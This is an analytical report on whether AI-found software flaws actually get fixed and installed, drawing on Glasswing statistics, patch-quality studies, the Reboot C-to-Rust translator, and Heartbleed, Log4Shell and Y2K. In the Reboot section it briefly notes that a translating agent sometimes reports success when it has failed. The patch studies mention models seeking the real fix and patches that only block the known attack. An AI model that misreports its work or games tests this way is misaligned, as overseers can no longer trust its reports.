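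AI can also harden software in ways that a count of patched flaws may not reflect. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the issues, spread across 25 projects, included protections that were switched off without warning. Some of the weaknesses led to fixes in OpenSSH, which many administrators use to control servers remotely.

### Doubts about the findings

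Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, is the most persistent outside critic of Glasswing's figures. His first complaint is that outsiders can't check most of the claims. Anthropic publishes a ledger in which each flaw first appears as a cryptographic fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone confirm later that Anthropic hasn't altered the details. It withholds the details until the disclosure period ends, because publishing them sooner would help attackers.

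The ledger's totals have always been lower than the dashboard's. In June, VulnCheck found 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, when the dashboard listed 88 advisories. In September, the ledger had 202 fixes and the dashboard 421, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By November, the ledger had 217 and the dashboard 629.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the ledger to conclude that maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws in two months, which would put the fixed share at about 4% of reported flaws. That is probably too low, because VulnCheck's own search found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws (CVEs). A catalogue entry does not prove that a patch exists, but this many entries make it likely that the ledger is out of date. The dashboard's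 12% is therefore the better estimate, though it relies on Anthropic's own reporting.

Garrity also questions how many of the findings matter. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated as of September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. By November the ledger listed more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419 others. Because of the duplicates, the number of real findings overstates how much Glasswing adds to security. They do not make Anthropic's 94% accuracy figure wrong, because a flaw that someone else has already reported is still real.

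The sharpest disagreement concerns curl, a widely used program for transferring data. CyberScoop reports that a Mythos scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code produced five "confirmed" flaws, of which the project's developers accepted one, as low severity. Anthropic's newer service later sent curl more reports. Of the 34 that the project published, the developers accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and had yet to judge nine. They had accepted 24% of those they had judged.

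Part of the gap between 24% and 94% comes from different standards, because the security firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainers will not fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. Developers and researchers have also searched curl for years with other tools, so fewer real flaws are left to find and a larger share of the results are mistakes. The curl figures are a poor guide to neglected projects, which most need hardening.

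### Four measures of progress

The AI model Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, and built an attack that would let someone forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched the library. We can't tell from the patch alone how much safer this has made people, because that also depends on how many of those devices have installed it and whether anyone would have attacked them.

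The **number of flaws found** is the best-known measure and the least informative, because it rises when people search harder, even if the software is no worse. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier (2026) quotes an estimate that 3% of all the critical flaws ever recorded had been found in the previous month, and calls this "a new world out there". One reader objected that the flaws had been there all along, so the surge could be good news. Judging whether it is requires the other three measures.

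Anthropic's dashboard, the GitHub pilot and the Linux reports all give figures for fixes written, but they differ in what they count as a fix. The dashboard describes a patched flaw as one for which maintainers have released a fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines it more loosely, as one for which a patch "has landed", which could mean only that the maintainers have changed their working copy of the code. The difference can be large, since only 14 of the 55 fixes in the GitHub pilot had reached an official release by mid-November.

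**Fixes installed.** Hardly anyone knows how many fixes users have installed. Anthropic reported in May that patched software was reaching users much more quickly, but its examples were companies issuing more patches, such as a release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks with over five times the usual number. The dashboard carries a warning that a patched flaw may not be widely patched in practice. The adoption shares for HTTPS, multi-factor authentication, DNSSEC and IPv6 are measures of this third kind, since they count what people use. Glasswing's 12% is of the second kind and can't be compared with them.

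Suppose 100 flaws each affect 1,000 machines, which gives attackers 100,000 openings. If maintainers patch 12 of the flaws and half the affected machines install each patch, defenders have closed 6,000 openings, or 6%. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on whether the patched flaws are in widely used software and whether that software updates itself.

**Attacks prevented.** Nobody has counted these either, and a count would require estimating what attackers would have done without the fixes. Anthropic cites one attack that its model helped stop, a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer at a partner bank. The criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The model helped the bank notice the fraud, which is valuable but is detection rather than hardening.

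### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

Records of exploited flaws are the nearest available substitute for a count of prevented attacks. VulnCheck lists a flaw as exploited when there is public evidence that attackers have used it, such as a company's advisory or an attack on a decoy machine. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, compares the first half of 2026 with earlier periods:

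| | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New CVEs | previous six months | up 45% |
| Newly exploited flaws | previous six months | 495, up 10% |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 196 (2024), 194 (2025) | about 200 |
| Exploited flaws already in use by publication day | 29% (2025) | 23% |
| Median time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |

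The number of exploited flaws therefore rose much more slowly than the number of reported ones. VulnCheck confirmed exploitation of 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. The shorter median time to exploitation is less reassuring. Garrity told Bressers, who hosts a podcast on open-source security, that attackers are probably moving faster, though better detection could also explain the change.

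Other trackers show the same general pattern but report different numbers. Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 new high and critical CVEs in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, while newly exploited flaws stayed at about 40. Insikt Group, a team of threat researchers, found 215 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 34% more than a year earlier, according to ThreatCluster's *Surge in Exploited CVEs and Malware Activity in H1 2026* (2026). The totals differ widely because each tracker has its own sources and rules for what counts. Even Insikt Group's 34% rise is well below the doubling that Rapid7 found in serious flaws.

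This is evidence against the fear that every newly reported flaw would quickly become an attack, but much weaker evidence that hardening works. Exploitation could stay level because defenders patched in time or because attackers already had more flaws than they could use. Garrity suggested to Bressers that the number of attackers may be the real limit, and that they tend to return to the same products. If so, patching flaws that nobody was going to exploit would leave the number of attacks unchanged until AI let more people attack or each attacker do more.

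Exploitation also tends to be discovered months or years after a flaw is published, so the 2026 figures will grow. They end in June, before the serious outages and cyberattacks of the autumn. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) mentions those attacks but gives no cause, so they can't yet count as evidence for or against AI-driven hardening.

Attackers have already exploited at least one flaw that Claude found. The flaw was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck saw attackers try to use it against its decoy machines. By November, VulnCheck had confirmed that attackers had exploited one more of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic.

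AI is also adding software that needs hardening. VulnCheck identified 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, including tools for building models and running agents. Matthews reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of other flaws in software built around a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws the researchers had made public, but many of the others still had none in late November.

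## Which delays can AI shorten, and which remain?

Hardening a system against a flaw takes up to seven stages, and AI has sped up some of them much more than others.

| Stage | What sets the pace | What AI has changed | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Skilled researchers' hours | Thousands of findings within weeks | Little, where the source code is public |
| Confirm it | Reproducing the flaw and judging its severity | Models build test attacks and discard many false alarms | Expert checks, disputes over severity |
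| Write the fix | Understanding the cause | A draft for a few dollars | Flaws that involve several parts of a program |
| Review the fix | The number of trusted maintainers | More reports and drafts to read | A maintainer's approval |
| Release it | Testing, and the number of supported versions | Pressure for shorter cycles | Builds, tests, certification |
| Install it | Fear of breakage, lack of staff time | Little public evidence of change | Maintenance windows, supplier contracts |
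| Replace what nobody can fix | Budgets and product lifetimes | Cheaper rewriting of old code | New hardware |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flaw takes 100 weeks to eliminate: 10 to find, 4 to confirm, 6 to write a fix, 10 to review it, 10 to release it and 60 to install it everywhere. If AI found the flaw instantly, the total would fall to 90 weeks. If AI also confirmed the flaw and wrote the fix instantly, the total would fall to 80. Halving the installation time, with no other change, would reduce the total to 70.

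Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Finding, confirming and writing make up 20% of the work in this example. Even if AI made these steps instant (infinite s), the whole process would be only 1.25 times faster.

The formula describes a single flaw and leaves out queues. Suppose a maintainer can deal with 10 reports a month and AI raises the number arriving from 8 to 40. The backlog then grows by 30 a month and reaches 360 after a year, when a new report at the back of the queue will wait three years. Faster finding has made the average fix slower, unless the maintainer can pick out the reports that matter. Project Glasswing showed signs of this problem, with six or seven new reports for every new patch.

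### How good are AI-written patches?

Companies are already using AI to draft fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme that the security firm runs with OpenAI. In its first week, the programme produced 64 proposed code changes for 19 open-source projects. Dozens of the firm's engineers worked on it, so the result does not show what AI can do alone.

The most disputed test of AI patches comes from the password-manager company 1Password. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious flaws in open-source software, including Copy Fail in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome. Each had to be fixed in several places. All six became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the real fixes in training.

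The team tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model worked in three ways, with a single attempt, with repeated attempts and a checking tool, and with free exploration. The team paired each way with nine prompts, some of which gave wrong information about the flaw, and ran each combination 20 times. That made 540 attempts per flaw for each model, or 6,480 across all flaws and both models. Both models then graded every patch. The team excluded 400 attempts in which a model had looked for the real fix.

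1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the revised results. Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something else, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one or did both. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompt contained only correct guidance and fell to 15% when it contained wrong guidance about the cause or the fix.

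Critics objected to both the design and the presentation of the 1Password study. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler) summarises a review by the firm behind Patch the Planet, which found that some prompts specified the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that the models ran at default effort settings. The review also found that 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the attack 1Password had supplied, though the reviewers agreed that blocking one attack is not a full repair. The firm had a stake in the argument because the 1Password paper criticises two patches from its programme. *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) points to arithmetic errors and neglected earlier research. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that the study did not measure how often human programmers get such fixes right.

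The lack of a human comparison is a serious gap, because people also write faulty patches. But wrong instructions cannot explain most of the failures, since accurate guidance raised the share of clean patches only to 31%. The limits on testing and effort may also have lowered that figure, and 1Password accepts that they may have limited the models.

Two other studies used more flaws. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 AI agents 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code, so that an agent could not repeat a fix from its training data. A successful patch had to stop many variations of the attack and leave the program's normal behaviour unchanged. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), from Northwestern University, instead ran the tests that each project's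 developers had written for their own fix. Pogorelec (2026) reports that study's results on 112 flaws in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*.

| Test | Stopped the known attack or crash | Passed the stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password, all prompts | 86% (critics' count, on part of the patches) | 26% |
| PatchBench, average of 11 agents | 83% | 45% |
| PatchBench, best agent | 97% | 59% |
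| Northwestern, newest model tested | about 90% | about 61% |

The three sets of flaws differ in difficulty, so the right-hand column is not a ranking of the models. PatchBench, for instance, includes only flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes. But in every test, far more patches stopped the known attack than repaired the flaw.

Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a program that runs Ruby code. One part of mruby packed a list of values wrongly, and another part crashed when it read the list. An agent added a check where the crash occurred, which stopped the known attack. But the list was still packed wrongly, and similar commands could still cause the error. Such a patch may be worse than none, because the maintainers will think they have solved the problem.

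Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per flaw increased the best agent's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Better models and instructions helped more. With the same supporting software, GPT-5 solved 42.3% of PatchBench and the later GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2%. In the Northwestern study, telling the AI how to build and test the code raised success on C and C++ flaws by 20 percentage points. AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, so current rates are probably higher.

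A low success rate mainly takes up reviewers' time. If 59% of AI-drafted patches are good, a reviewer has to read about 1.7 for each usable one, and at 26%, about 3.8. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written one. If so, AI drafts save little time on such flaws. Wheeler expects them to save more on the many flaws that need a change in only one place, where AI can be especially good once it knows what to fix.

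### Fixes that never reach users

Programmers usually work on a project's main branch, the current working copy of its code, while users run earlier releases. To protect those users, a maintainer has to copy each security fix into every version the project still supports, a step called backporting that is easy to forget.

*Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security who looks for "backport gaps", flaws that maintainers have fixed on the main branch but not in the latest release. These gaps are dangerous because the public fix shows attackers where to look. Nisimi reports that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security problem, and that their notes often cite its advisory number. But only they know which versions they still support, and small teams tend to put new features first. Some projects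 had set up a label to copy fixes automatically but never used it.

Nisimi says his scans have found thousands of gaps. That number comes from one researcher at a security company, and some of the gaps may be harmless. Still, AI could plausibly shorten this delay a lot. Somebody has already worked out the fix, so what remains is to notice the gap, adapt the code to the older version and test it. A maintainer then has to publish the release.

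Some software suppliers have changed their release schedules to cope with the number of flaws. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, had used a four-week cycle for regular kernel updates since August 2023, according to Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)*. Two-week cycles carried fixes for the most serious flaws. Canonical's *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy* announced a single two-week cycle in September 2026, with updates published weekly. Pogorelec's *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (2026) adds that customers who can't wait will be able to take fixes from an uncertified fast lane.

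The new schedule halves the cycle for ordinary fixes, but serious fixes already had a two-week cycle and will gain less. AI is only part of the reason for the change. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes Canonical's explanation that kernel developers now issue their own entries in the public catalogue of flaws and have listed thousands of bugs, because almost any kernel bug could affect security.

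Canonical also aims to offer a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's publication. The Copy Fail flaw became public on 29 April 2026, and Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) reports that the kernel team began its next security cycle early, on 3 May. While engineers built and tested the new kernels, Ubuntu's security team sent out a change that switched off the vulnerable component. A workaround like this can protect users until the new kernels are ready, but anyone who needs the component has to do without it or stay exposed.

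### Why people delay installing fixes

OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. When asked why they postpone fixes, 28% cited the risk of breaking something and 22% cited a lack of time. Among teams with a dedicated person or group for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams. Teams with such a role probably have more staff in general, so the role may not explain the whole difference.

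AI is also adding to the work. In the same survey, 60% of respondents said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their software, and each component needs its own updates. The article's author runs a company that helped sponsor the survey, but the finding is plausible.

Some delays depend more on when a patch can be installed, and who can install it, than on how good it is. A factory may be able to restart a control system only during a planned shutdown, and a hospital's contract may let only the supplier change the software on a scanner. In either case, a patch that arrives a month earlier may still be installed on the same day.

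### Translating C into Rust

Engineers can remove most of a C program's memory errors together by rewriting it in Rust, rather than patching them one at a time. Until recently, the labour made this far too expensive for most old code.

C lets any part of a program keep a pointer, a record of where some data is in memory, and use it to change the data. The programmer has to keep track of which part should release that memory and when. Rust gives each piece of data one owner, and its compiler must confirm that other parts borrow the data safely. A translator therefore has to work out ownership and borrowing rules that the C programmer may never have written down, and often reorganise the program around them. Older translation tools avoid this by copying the C program's structure, which produces Rust with few of the language's safety guarantees.

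DARPA's *TRACTOR* describes a US defence research programme to translate C automatically into Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write. The programme combines language models with tools that analyse code as written and as it runs. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results. Bradley and Sastry's Great Refactor is meant to complement this research by applying the best available tools to widely used libraries. It would start with libraries that have few maintainers and enough tests to check a translation, such as those that read files or handle network traffic.

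#### A working example

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, an AI system that translated six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. The C versions had 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Interpreters are worth translating because they often handle untrusted input, but they are hard to translate in pieces because one feature may involve code in many files.

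Reboot deals with this by simplifying the program before translating it:

1. AI agents list the features of the C program and plan an order for removing them.
2. They remove the features step by step and test the smaller program each time. For mujs, which runs JavaScript, they end with a version that can do little more than print a greeting.
3. They translate this smallest version into Rust.
4. They put the features back in stages, testing the whole Rust program after each stage.

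Separate agents check the work, because the translating agent sometimes reports success when it has failed. A person steps in when the system gets stuck. Each program took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780, and needed 1 to 11 of these interventions, each lasting about five minutes.

All six translations passed every test the system had been given, and between 62% and 92% of separate tests it had never seen. To check security, the researchers put 20 old flaws back into mujs before translating it, and the Rust version no longer had the memory errors. Most translated programs typically took about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long to run as the originals.

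#### Who checks and maintains the new code?

Translating the six programs, about 70,000 lines in total, cost roughly $4,000 to $9,400, or 6 to 13 cents a line. At that price, translating the Great Refactor's 100 million lines would cost $6 million to $13 million. That is more than the $5 million Bradley and Sastry set aside for AI services but a small part of their $100 million budget. Larger programs may cost more per line, though AI prices may fall.

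Human review is much harder to scale up. The proposal includes 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations. Working about 220 days a year for five years, each would have to check some 6,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read carefully. Automatic tests would have to do most of the checking, but they can miss errors. Reboot's programs passed all the supplied tests and still failed 8% to 38% of the unseen ones.

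Bradley and Sastry recognise that human review has become the main bottleneck. They expect AI to help, because research suggests that models are better at judging work than at producing it. Translation is also easier to check than patching, because the original program shows what the output should be. Testers can run both versions on millions of inputs and look for differences. This will not catch every error, but nobody has to read the code until the two versions disagree.

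Somebody then has to maintain the Rust version. The existing maintainers may not know Rust, and if they keep developing the C version, someone must port every later change to Rust. The proposal's budget includes five people to encourage adoption and $10 million in grants to maintainers. The proposal also acknowledges that new code gives little protection to organisations that don't install it.

### Could AI take over review and installation?

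*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), an essay in the security magazine CSO, describes a hypothetical "self-healing network" in which AI agents continuously scan software and patch the flaws they find. AI could also test each update on a copy of the customer's system before installing it. That would address the fear that an update will break something, the most common reason for delay in the OpenSSF survey. Parts of this already exist, such as Cloudflare's automatic trials of new encryption settings and Anthropic's service for maintainers who accept unchecked findings.

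According to the same essay, AI will probably not patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a patch requires a broader understanding of the system. Software suppliers currently decide when their customers get patches, so licence agreements would have to change, and someone would have to accept liability for updates that go wrong. Attackers might also manipulate the defending AI. In response to 1Password's study, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them instead of just reading them, but keeping experts as the final reviewers "at current model capabilities".

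Anthropic's wording suggests that it objects to today's error rate, which should fall. The difficulty of checking AI patches may last longer. PatchBench's strictest tests compare each patch with a correct fix, which a maintainer facing a new flaw doesn't have.

Accountability is a separate obstacle that better models alone will not remove. A hospital that lets AI update a patient monitor needs to know who is responsible if an update fails, even if failures are rare. A good safety record might persuade regulators and insurers to accept automatic updates, but building that record takes time too. AI will therefore probably take over updates sooner at companies that write and run their own software, since they can reverse a bad update and already bear the consequences. Progress will be slower where the supplier, the operator and the person at risk are all different.

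### Devices with no way to update

Internet-connected cameras, cars, refrigerators and industrial equipment often run poor or outdated software. CSO's essay notes that many of these products have no security team to update them, and that some cannot be patched.

Even when a fix exists, there may be no way to get it onto the device. In 2017, researchers disclosed several flaws in Dnsmasq, a networking program with one main maintainer that was built into many home routers. Bradley and Sastry list it among their examples because the flaws let attackers run their own code on affected devices. The maintainer could fix Dnsmasq, but each router maker then had to add the fix to its own software and get the update onto customers' routers. If a manufacturer has closed or ended support for a model, nobody is left to do this, even if an AI writes a perfect patch.

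The owner can disconnect such a device or put a filter in front of it to block attacks. The essay suggests that AI could inspect incoming traffic and stop malicious messages before they reach the vulnerable software. This would help a power company with staff to run the filter more than a household that doesn't know its camera is vulnerable.

If a device cannot be updated, its owner has to replace it. Suppose, as an invented example, that owners replace 10,000 such cameras at an even rate over ten years. After three years, 7,000 would still be in use, however quickly AI found a flaw in them. Only a recall, a ban or a cheaper replacement would remove them sooner.

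## Are these technologies the right comparison for AI-driven hardening?

AI-driven hardening may go faster than the five past rollouts, because most of them needed many organisations to agree, few responded to an urgent danger, and people did all the work. But it may also go slower. HTTPS, the only one near completion, had unusually powerful companies behind it, and its share of page loads doesn't show how many neglected servers still lack it. The standard that sites had to meet also hardly changed, whereas AI keeps finding new weaknesses.

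The need for agreement can't be the whole explanation, since multi-factor authentication and Rust don't require it and have still spread slowly. The effects of urgency and labour are harder to judge from the five rollouts. Emergency patching is a better test of urgency, and the year 2000 repair shows what a fixed deadline and a lot of paid labour can do.

### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the OpenSSL project announced the Heartbleed flaw in its encryption software, which ran on a large share of web servers. An attacker could send a server a short message, overstate its length and ask for it back. The server would then return up to 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or secret keys. The fix was a simple check on the length.

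In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues tested servers by sending an empty message. Repaired servers ignored it and vulnerable ones sent back meaningless filler, so the test never read private data. The team scanned Alexa's list of a million popular sites and random 1% samples of the public internet. A bug in the scanner caused it to miss between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers.

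Nobody had scanned before the announcement, so the team estimated from the server software in use that 24–55% of HTTPS sites on the list had been vulnerable. The 500 most popular sites were all safe within 48 hours. Across the whole list, 11.5% of HTTPS sites were still vulnerable after two days and 3.1% after two months, so operators had fixed 87–94% of the vulnerable sites in two months. Allowing for the scanner's misses lowers those figures by less than two percentage points. By comparison, HTTPS took about 6.6 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption.

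Most of this patching happened in the first two weeks, and then it nearly stopped. More than six years later, Kopriva (2020), in *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear*, found 204,878 vulnerable machines listed in Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. That is about a tenth of the 2 million HTTPS servers that Durumeric and colleagues estimated were vulnerable two days after the announcement. The comparison is rough because Shodan's records can be out of date, though most of the entries Kopriva checked by hand were correct.

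Operators were also much less thorough about replacing keys and certificates. An attacker might have copied a site's secret key before the patch, so owners needed a new key and certificate too. Of the servers still vulnerable after two days, 73% had the patch within a month, but only 10% of the vulnerable sites had a new certificate. One in seven of the sites with a new certificate had reused the old key, so the new certificate didn't protect them if that key had been stolen.

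### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep a log of events. In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The maintainers released a fix within a day, on 10 December. But Log4j was built into thousands of other products, and nobody had a list of them. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, describes companies rushing to find out where they used it.

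Google (2021) measured the Log4j repair in Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages. It counted a package as fixed once its maintainers released a newer stable version without the vulnerable code. In less than a week, maintainers had fixed 4,620 of 35,863 affected packages, or 13%. Google later narrowed the count to the roughly 17,000 packages that used the vulnerable part of Log4j, and 25% of those had a fix by 19 December. More than 80% of the packages in the original count used Log4j only through another package, often several steps removed. Each maintainer in such a chain may have to wait for the previous one to release a fix.

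Automatic updates can shorten that wait. A Java package usually specifies an exact version of each component it uses, so its maintainer has to change the version number by hand to adopt a fix. Packages in npm, the JavaScript package registry, usually accept a range of versions, so a program can pick up the fix the next time someone builds it. Google didn't measure how much time this saves, and it warns that the same mechanism can introduce new faults. Someone still has to install the rebuilt program.

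Later figures come from companies that sell security tools. Tenable (2022) used more than 500 million tests of computers, web applications and other assets. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* counts downloads from Maven Central, and HEAL Security's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* reports an earlier figure from Sonatype's data.

| What the share counts | Early reading | Later reading |
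|---|---|---|
| Assets vulnerable to Log4Shell (Tenable) | 10%, December 2021 | 2.5%, October 2022 |
| Log4j downloads that were vulnerable versions (Sonatype) | 41%, February–March 2022 | 13%, 2025 |

Tenable's figures imply a 75% reduction in ten months, but 72% of organisations still had the flaw, and 29% of the vulnerable assets had become vulnerable again after being free of it. Companies keep adding machines and programs, some of which bring back the old Log4j. Downloads are a less precise measure, since automated systems and security researchers account for some of them. But around 40 million vulnerable downloads in a year suggest that developers are still building the flaw into software four years after the fix.

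Attackers are also still trying to exploit Log4Shell. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026) recorded 704,407 connections carrying Log4Shell attacks to monitored addresses in India between December 2021 and October 2025. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for "a decade or longer".

### Can every flaw be an emergency?

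Urgency speeds up patching. Projects in *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026) took an average of 5.83 days to fix Log4Shell. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) gives a more typical figure, a median of 117 days from publication of a flaw to a fixed release, which is about twenty times as long. That figure covers libraries from the Apache Software Foundation, which also oversees Log4j. One figure is a mean and the other a median, and the projects differ, but those differences could hardly explain the whole gap.

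The Review Board found that emergency work on Log4Shell delayed work on other flaws. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on Log4Shell. If it treated 100 flaws a year this way, it would need 3.3 million hours, the full-time work of about 1,800 people. Project Glasswing alone had reported more than 5,000 flaws by November 2026. Most of them are far less serious than Log4Shell, so the ordinary pace is a better guide to how quickly they will be fixed.

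AI could reduce those hours, since many of them presumably went on finding copies of Log4j, which AI tools might do quickly. But on most web servers, Heartbleed required no such search and only a small fix, and 27% of the servers that were vulnerable after two days were still vulnerable after a month, probably because nobody was paying attention to them.

### The year 2000 repair

Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Organisations had to find and correct the affected code by a deadline that nobody could postpone. The White House told federal agencies to finish fixing their "mission-critical" systems by March 1999, nine months before the deadline.

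The agencies' own reports give an unusually complete record of their progress. The first and fourth readings below come from *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress. The second and third come from Nextgov's *GAO* (1998), the fifth from the Clinton White House, and the last from later GAO testimony (1999).

| Date | Federal mission-critical systems ready for 2000 |
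|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| November 1997 | 27% |
| February 1998 | 35% |
| May 1998 | 40% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| March 1999 | 92% |

In June 1998 a GAO official warned Congress that agencies would miss the deadline at their current pace. They had gained 13 percentage points in six months, and at that rate they would have reached 92% in May 2000, but they reached it more than a year earlier. For the whole period, the log-odds formula gives a time of about 2.2 years to go from 10% to 90%, a third of the time for HTTPS.

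The Y2K repair effort is the best evidence that the five rollouts may underestimate how fast AI-driven hardening could go. The repairs took a lot of human labour, but organisations paid for enough of it because they believed in the deadline. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the United States spent about $100 billion, of which $8.5 billion was federal. The total is about a thousand times the budget that Bradley and Sastry propose for rewriting open-source libraries in Rust. To achieve something comparable on that budget, AI would have to do much more work per dollar. Perhaps it can, since it has translated programs for a few cents a line.

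The figures make the repair look somewhat better than it was. Agencies reported their own progress, and the count left out systems they considered less important, some of which they postponed. Many repairs were temporary, and abroad most consisted of setting the computer's clock back. Some of the work may also have been unnecessary, since countries that had done much less had few serious problems. Slate notes that the Senate committee never looked closely at whether the money was well spent. This possible waste matters for judging the programme's value, but not for judging how quickly organisations can change their systems when they are convinced they must.

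The year 2000 repair was easier than AI-driven hardening in other ways. Everyone knew the type of error in advance, fixes stayed effective, and nobody was trying to exploit the systems that had not yet been fixed. Each organisation expected to suffer from its own failures, whereas much of the harm from an insecure router or software library falls on other people.

### Is HTTPS too flattering a case?

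HTTPS had unusually strong control points, but patching has some too. Ten networks, nearly all run by hosting or cloud companies, held more than half of the servers vulnerable to Heartbleed. On 22 and 23 April 2014 a few of those companies patched their machines, and the vulnerable share of all HTTPS servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. Log4Shell had no such control point, because no single company could update the products that contained it.

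The objection about page loads is stronger. Kopriva (2025), in *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025*, found that a little over a million web servers still supported SSLv3, an obsolete form of the encryption behind HTTPS, in December 2025, although their owners needed only to turn off an old option. The number had fallen quickly, from almost 2 million in January, but these servers barely show up in figures for page loads.

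Warning owners about a security problem doesn't always get it fixed. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes sending warnings about 5,806 exposed healthcare systems to 550 email addresses. Four weeks later, the total number of exposed systems had fallen by 150, or 1.64%. The paper concludes that the owners had exposed the systems on purpose, but many warnings may never have reached anyone responsible, as the researchers often had to rely on hosting companies to pass them on. Warnings worked better for Heartbleed, which was already famous and had a patch available when they were sent. Durumeric and colleagues contacted operators in two waves, compared those they had warned with those they hadn't yet, and found that a warning raised the rate of patching by 47%.

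### A moving target

Even a successful fix can become out of date. After the first Log4j fix, researchers examined the code more closely and found further flaws, and the maintainers issued three more versions by 28 December. Anyone who had patched on the first day had to patch again during the holidays.

A surge in searching for flaws can also subside. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) studied OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed. Reports rose from about 4 flaws a year before Heartbleed to about 30 a year from 2014 to 2016. Only five of the 91 flaws reported in those three years were in code written after Heartbleed. The rate then fell to about 7 a year, close to its level just before Heartbleed, and the flaws were less severe. This is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that concentrated effort can clear much of an old backlog in about three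 years. But the low rate after 2016 includes only flaws that people could find, and AI may find more.

Attackers learn from fixes as well. The Log4j maintainers discussed their fix in public from 29 November 2021, eleven days before releasing it. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a picture of a working attack, and the Review Board thought the company might have worked out the attack from a test version of the fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such clues into attacks, making private disclosure less useful and fast releases more important.

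*Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) reports that the gap between publication of a flaw and the first confirmed attack has shrunk from ten months to three hours in five years, while organisations take 243 days on average to patch. Three hours can't be typical of all flaws, since VulnCheck found a median gap of 80 days for those exploited in the first half of 2026. By either measure, attacks often begin before organisations install the patch.

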